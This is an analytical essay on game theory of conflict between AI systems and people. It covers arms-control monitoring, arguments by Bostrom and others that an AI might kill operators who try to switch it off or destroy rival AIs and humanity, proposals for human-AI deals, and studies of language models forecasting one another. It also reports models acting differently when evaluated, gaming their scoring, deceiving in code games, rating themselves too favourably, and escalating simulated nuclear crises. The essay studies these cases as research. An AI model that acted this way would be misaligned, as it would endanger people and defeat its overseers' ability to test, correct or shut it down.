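Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of monitoring a state without endangering it. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the monitoring threatens the state's security. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, states keep arming, although they could all save money by stopping.

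In the attack-or-wait game, attacking a peaceful rival has a payoff of 6, which is 4 less than the payoff from peace, so a peaceful rival can safely reveal anything that raises the payoff from attacking by less than 4. If an inspection also revealed the location of the rival's command centre, and this raised the payoff from attacking to 12, the inspector would attack even after learning that the rival was peaceful. The rival would do better to let the inspector see less, as long as the inspector still saw enough to bring its estimate of the danger below 40%.

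AI systems might be better able than states to reveal their plans without revealing their vulnerabilities. DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box would report what a program had decided and delete the rest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's inner workings, as one way AI systems might make their commitments verifiable. But a tool that can reveal an agent's plans can probably reveal its vulnerabilities too, unless someone restricts what the tool reports.

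Technical solutions also need two willing parties. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must first be open to a deal, and that each wants the best terms as well as the benefits of cooperation. Uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). A state that no longer knows what to expect from its rival may decide that monitoring is worthwhile, as the attack-or-wait game predicts when forecasting takes few enough resources.

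### Would an AI remove its rivals, or the people who could build them?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with an open-ended goal would in many situations have an instrumental reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals, possibly including humans. He also thought it would have reason to take the resources people use. Neither reason depends on people being unpredictable. Operators who tried to switch the AI off would still be a threat to it even if it foresaw exactly when they would try, although foresight might let it stop them without killing anyone.

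A related argument is that humans are dangerous to an AI mainly because they could build another one. A pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by A. Nobody, who calls it speculative, uses this argument to predict war between AI systems. The most advanced system would attack other AIs first, because they are more dangerous than people and easier to destroy. A cyberattack combined with strikes on a few data centres might be enough, whereas killing everyone on Earth would take millions of machines and years of monitoring. After destroying its rivals, the system would attack humanity to stop anyone from building new ones.

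An essay by A. Nobody considers the possibility that AI systems might cooperate, but argues that one system intent on destroying the others would force all of them to strike first. This does not follow. With the payoffs in the table, an agent should wait unless the chance of attack is above 40%, so one hostile agent in a hundred would not give it enough reason to attack the other ninety-nine. At 1%, striking first would be better only if the victim of a surprise attack ended up with less than −400. Total destruction might be that bad, but then an agent would also have strong reasons to keep backups, hide copies of itself or spend resources on a good forecast. The essay compares the situation to nuclear weapons, which spread because states feared each other, but so far no nuclear power has launched a pre-emptive nuclear attack on another.

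According to A. Nobody, the attacking system would also wait until it had found all of its rival's backups, because a rival that survived in part could come back. It would therefore have to inspect the rival thoroughly before attacking, and would learn a great deal about the rival's intentions in the process. It might then find that the rival could be a peaceful partner, or that it could be contained.

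The argument that an AI would attack people to stop them from building new rivals is harder to dismiss. People who pose no threat today could build a rival next year, however predictable they are in the meantime. But they would need chips, electricity and large data centres. An AI able to kill everyone could probably watch or disable those instead, at less risk to itself. It would prefer to kill everyone only if it expected people to eventually get around its controls and had little use for them alive.

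### Could people and AI systems reach a deal instead?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Since war would be wasteful for both sides, he asks what might stop them from reaching a deal.

Two rivals may fail to reach a peaceful deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of them, leaving 80 for the winner. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 48 from war, so they can still agree to split the 100 equally. If each thinks its chance is above 62.5%, each expects more than 50 and no deal can satisfy both. At 70%, for example, each expects 56.

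Goldstein argues that AI capabilities would be hard to judge, partly because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, nobody can fully read how the systems reach their plans, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. He recognises that this difficulty alone wouldn't make the two sides disagree, since both could put the odds at 50%. He adds that they could still disagree because they analyse evidence differently, because each has a reason to bluff, or because people are overconfident from thinking of AI systems as tools. Overconfidence seems the most worrying of these, because people who don't believe their opponent can fight won't offer it anything.

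Another obstacle is that the AI systems keep improving. Like the declining state in the two-year example, humanity would have a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresaw this might attack even earlier. Sudden jumps in ability would be especially dangerous because they would leave both sides less time to adjust the terms of a deal. Some of the terms most likely to be negotiated would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

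Goldstein fears a war would be hard to limit. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets 0. So restraint is better only if the other side is at least 50% likely to show it too. Human armies can rely on obvious limits, such as a border, a coastline or a ban on one type of weapon. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory that its enemy could agree to spare.

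Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, giving AI systems territory and letting them take part in democratic politics. A cap would address the problem of growing power most directly, if both humans and AI systems could verify it. Territory and votes might give the two sides more in common, but they would also strengthen the AI systems, which is the kind of shift in power that Goldstein warns about.

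In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein model humanity and a single AI as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. By default this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so a side that could predict the other's move would still attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small deals that together would be worth more than what either could gain by attacking. The proposal depends on courts continuing to enforce an AI's rights when people want its property, and on AI systems continuing to need human partners.

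Trade can make peace a better choice than an attack that would probably succeed. Suppose victory is worth 100 to an AI, defeat −100 and peace 40. The AI should attack only if its chance of winning is above 70%. If trade doubles the value of peace to 80, that threshold rises to 90%. An AI that is unsure how people would respond to an attack may also be unsure that it would win, so human unpredictability can give it a reason to keep the peace.

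### What if one side is far stronger?

Goldstein leaves out AI systems much weaker than humanity, which would pose little risk, and those much stronger, which would lose almost nothing in a war. He compares the second case to people stepping on anthills.

When one side is overwhelmingly strong, it matters little who strikes first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that this can make peace easier to keep. The strong side doesn't need to pre-empt an attack it could easily survive, and the weak side gains little by surprising an opponent that will beat it anyway. But in their model, peace also requires the weak side to keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

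Suppose a very strong agent gets 6 from a war with a weak rival, no matter who starts it, and 10 from peace. It should wait however likely the rival is to attack, because waiting never leaves it worse off than attacking. If it gets 12 from war instead, it should attack even a rival it knows is peaceful. In both cases, a forecast of whether the rival will attack is useless to it. Openness can save a peaceful agent from an equal that fears it, but not from a far stronger agent that would profit from taking what it has. To be safe from that agent, it needs to be more valuable as a partner than as a victim, or to have protection that doesn't depend on the stronger agent's fear.

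## How well can today's AI systems predict one another?

Alice's sandbox test assumes that the AI she tests is the one she will deal with, that it can't tell the test from a real deal, that she can forecast its random choices or at least put a limit on them, and that she has the resources to run the test. Researchers have begun to measure how closely language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit these assumptions, and how well the models forecast each other.

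### Who can test what?

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on the instructions, tools and settings added afterwards. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run an exact copy. Others keep the weights private and run the models themselves, and customers send requests to them.

| Who wants the forecast | What they can usually do | What they usually lack |
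|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Run exact copies and study the weights | Knowledge of every situation the model will meet |
| A business that builds an agent on the model | Test the agent with its own instructions and tools | Private weights, and control over later changes to the model |
| A competitor | Buy access to the same model | The instructions and tools behind the rival's agent |
| Another agent in a deal | Read messages and look up past dealings | Almost everything else |

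Unless Bobble lets Alice run its agent, she has no more access to it than another agent in a deal would. She gains little by learning which model Bobble uses, because the same model may be honest under one set of instructions and steal under another.

A model's behavior can also depend on its settings. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied twelve versions of language models from six companies. Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question when it could reason in writing first, but refused the same question when that setting was off. The researchers published all their measurements because companies change their models, so a later test might give different results. A client who tests the right agent today may therefore find that it has changed by next month.

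### How many test runs are enough?

Language models usually pick each word at random from calculated probabilities, so the same request can lead to different actions. Someone who controls the whole system can sometimes replay the same random numbers to reproduce an action. An outsider like Alice can only run the agent many times and count how often it takes each action, so she learns only the odds.

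Alice can still estimate an upper limit on those odds. If an AI stole at least one time in five, fewer than 5% of testers would see it behave honestly 14 times in a row. So after 14 honest runs, she can be fairly confident that blind trust is worth the risk. The number of runs she needs rises quickly as she becomes more demanding. The prices below assume an invented cost of $20 a run.

| Theft rate she wants to rule out | Honest runs needed | Price |
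|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | $280 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $5,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $59,900 |

In Alice's game a test is never worth more than $20,000, so she could afford to rule out a theft rate of one in a hundred but not a rate of one in a thousand. Long tasks that involve tools and several parties are also much harder to test than short questions. Blandfort and Pawar describe such tasks as expensive to construct and difficult to measure faithfully.

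These numbers are useful only if the test resembles the situation being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by generating new scenarios similar to those in existing safety tests, measuring how each model behaved in them, and using the results to forecast its behaviour in the original tests. This was the most expensive method they tried, yet the correlation between forecast and actual behaviour was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It was much higher, at 0.56, on one set of tests, which checked whether agents would act against the people they worked for.

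The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites several studies in which language models behaved differently when they recognised that they were being evaluated. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore weaker grounds for trust than the theory assumes.

### Can language models read each other's programs?

Alice could ask a language model to read Bobble's program instead of running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this skill in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 programs that people wrote to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

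The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing program names. It still scored 84% after they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it wasn't just recognising labels such as "tit for tat". The other models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning first. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80%. Programs that used random numbers were harder to classify.

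These scores are hard to judge because the paper's table of results doesn't include a baseline. If 70% of the programs always cooperated, someone who predicted cooperation every time would score 70% without reading any code. But o4-mini dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

The theorems about simulation assume that the simulator is never wrong. Suppose instead that Alice's $7,000 test passes 12% of thieves and fails 12% of honest AIs. When she tests, Bobble expects $22,000 from an honest AI (88% of $25,000) and $18,000 from a thief (12% of $150,000). Honesty still pays better under a test, so the two can still do business. In the new equilibrium, 11% of AIs steal instead of 7%, Alice tests 97% of the time, and her expected payoff falls from $16,250 to about $11,300.

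But if the test is wrong more than one time in seven, a thief earns more than an honest AI even when Alice tests every time. Bobble would then always send a thief, so Alice would walk out. With this much to steal, a test that is right 85% of the time is useless as the only safeguard, while 88% is just good enough. Real agents are also harder to read than these short programs, because most of their behaviour comes from weights that nobody can read like code.

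### What do models do when they can read each other's code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both sides wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other's code while they played. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

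The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, though the copies still responded to each other. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, rated only about 10% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, there was little to gain from reading code during play, because simple programs similar to tit for tat did almost as well as anything else. Agents that meet repeatedly and can retaliate may get from a record of past behaviour most of what Alice needs a simulation for in a single deal.

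Openness didn't guarantee cooperation either. The researchers used the payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, agents that only maximised their own payoff replaced both.

### Can they forecast an opponent from its moves?

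Most agents will have to judge each other by what they do. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models play 50 rounds of hide-and-seek against small programs. In each round, both players pick one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The researchers wrote the programs' rules, so they knew the exact probability of every move a program could make.

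In this game, a player who chooses by coin toss will break even on average against any opponent. Against a program that tries to work out how its opponent learns, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-weight version lost more, 13.0 as seeker and 16.1 as hider. The program must therefore have predicted the models' choices better than chance.

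GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, could use information about its opponent but had trouble inferring that information from past moves. When the researchers gave it the opponent's complete rules, its forecasts in a six-match test were within 0.001 of the true probability at 96% of the points checked. When it had to estimate what the opponent expected it to do from the history of moves alone, its squared error averaged 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have got by always answering "50%". In another six matches, telling GPT-5.4 what the opponent really expected raised how often it picked the better move from 67% to 96%.

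Training helped a smaller model in much the same way. When given the opponent's type and settings, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to forecast moves with an average squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. Without those details, its forecasts were much less accurate, and further training made up only part of the difference. These results suggest that an agent that wants others to predict it should explain its rules, because letting them watch it play may not be enough.

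Payne's simulated nuclear crises also required models to forecast each other. Before each move, a model predicted its rival's next action on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the average error was 85 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini 3 Flash. These errors are hard to judge without knowing how well a simpler rule would have done, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last move.

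The forecasts failed badly when a deadline changed how a rival behaved. In one game, Claude was close to winning on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

### Can a model say what it will do?

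The easiest way to forecast what an AI will do would be to ask it. In nine sets of tests, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model did things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, lie or break a rule. They then compared several ways of forecasting which situations would produce each behaviour most often.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
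| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Models' descriptions of themselves were therefore almost useless. Even when they could see the test questions, models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. They also described themselves too favourably. On tests where a high score meant harmful behaviour, they estimated their own scores to be about 15 percentage points lower than a typical AI agent's.

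Measuring other models works best on average, but not where models differ most. This method had a correlation of 0.89 on tests of reward hacking, in which a model games the way it is scored, but −0.09 on one test of agents that had to follow a company's policies. Alice's problem resembles the policy test, so she would not learn much about Bobble's AI assistant from a good record for AI assistants in general.

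Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the particular predictions they were trained to make, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

Other studies are more favourable to self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations do, even when the other model is stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. It also reports the objection that models are simply better at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself.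 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. The findings may be compatible, since a model could have some access to how it reaches a single answer and still not know how often it lies across hundreds of situations.

### Do copies of one model cooperate?

If models are best at predicting what resembles them, two copies of one model should predict each other easily. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. Such an agent doesn't know for certain what it will do, so each choice it considers is evidence about what similar agents will do. This evidential reasoning can lead two copies to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

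In the earlier payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the victim gets nothing. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability m, whichever choice that is. Cooperating yields 3m on average and defecting yields m + 5(1 − m), so cooperation is better when the agents are similar enough for m to be above 5/7, or about 71%.

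The theory covers idealised agents whose beliefs already include the true description of the world and of themselves. It also allows for bad outcomes. For example, an agent might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible world, and so never try anything that could prove it wrong. Meulemans and colleagues point out that language models also learn to predict both actions and observations, but it is not yet known whether ordinary training gives them the same abilities.

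The language-model experiments above give little reason to expect copies to cooperate automatically. All of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's players were copies of Kimi K2, yet the deceivers took some advantage of the cooperators because their instructions differed. Each model in Payne's study also played one game against itself. When Claude played Claude, one copy had threatened strategic nuclear war by the sixth turn, and no model offered a concession in any game. Neither study was designed to test whether models treat a copy differently from a stranger. A proper test would tell some players that they faced a copy and others that they didn't.

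There is better evidence that small learning agents can learn to cooperate by working out whom they are facing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half their games were against another learning agent and half were against a simple program with randomly chosen rules, and they weren't told which they were facing. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over ten training runs.

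The agents learned to defect instead when the researchers told them who their opponent was, or when they only ever met other learners. In Weis and colleagues' explanation, an agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy during the game adapts in a way the opponent can exploit, by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents both try to exploit each other this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

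Making an opponent's identity known can remove the behaviour that leads to cooperation. Agents did not need to predict their own actions to cooperate. One of the two training methods used a model that forecast the agent's own actions as well as its opponent's, while the other was a standard method with no such model, and both led to cooperation. An agent that adapts predictably also needs some protection, because a fixed agent of this kind lost out when the researchers trained a new agent specifically to exploit it.

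### Does the stronger agent predict the weaker one better?

It seems natural that a more capable agent would forecast a weaker one better than the weaker one would forecast it. An agent's actions depend on what it knows, so a good forecast has to account for that knowledge. The stronger agent can understand everything the weaker one is considering and has computing power to spare for working through its plans. The weaker agent may not know that some of the stronger one's options exist.

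This is doubtful as a general rule. Like Yampolskiy's proof, it doesn't hold for a weaker agent that can run a copy of the stronger one. A weak agent's mistakes, such as a beginner's in chess, can also be harder to guess than a strong agent's best move.

The experiments only partly support the rule. Larger models read code better. With written reasoning, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion weights classified 84% of the original programs correctly, compared with 75% for the 7-billion version. But in hide-and-seek, the larger Qwen model lost more heavily to a far simpler program than the smaller one did. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that the most advanced models predict themselves better than smaller ones do. They also gave each model's record to Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than several of the models it had to forecast. Its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19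 when the models forecast themselves from the same records.

A direct test would have strong and weak models forecast each other with the same information, and none of these studies did that. For now, access to an agent's rules or records seems to matter at least as much as the forecaster's ability.

### Is predictability on anyone's list?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, lists 27 properties that could affect how agents deal with each other. Predictability isn't one of them. The closest entries are consistency, transparency, credibility, exploitability and theory of mind, the ability to model what others want and how they will respond.

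Splitting predictability up this way makes sense because the parts can have opposite effects. The Foundation doesn't call any of its properties good or bad in itself, since that depends on an agent's other properties and where people use it. It does ask whether an agent can share some private information while protecting the rest, an ability the startup partner with the guessable password needed.

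The Foundation recommends measuring how much of each property an agent has and, separately, how that property affects the results when agents interact. It warns against relying on simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Language models' training data probably includes discussions of these games, the models' choices can change with the wording, and they may cooperate because they are poor strategists rather than because they are safe partners. This warning applies to much of the evidence above. The Foundation also cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which argues that failures between agents could be catastrophic.

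### Has an AI attacked a rival because it couldn't predict it?

None of these experiments shows an AI system attacking a rival because it couldn't predict what the rival would do. Payne's crises come closest, since the models had to forecast rivals that could destroy them. In a scenario built around the fear of a first strike, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. But that fear was written into the scenario, and Payne didn't vary how predictable the rivals were. He also found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a strong reputation for doing what they said, the opposite of what you'd expect if unpredictability drove the attacks.

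Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with the two rivals from the attack-or-wait game, one with a known 30% chance of attacking and one whose chance is equally likely to be zero or 60%. A model should treat them alike, because the average danger is the same. Researchers could also let the model pay for a forecast or offer the rival a deal. If it still attacked the rival whose chance was uncertain more often, they would have evidence that unpredictability itself can provoke an attack.
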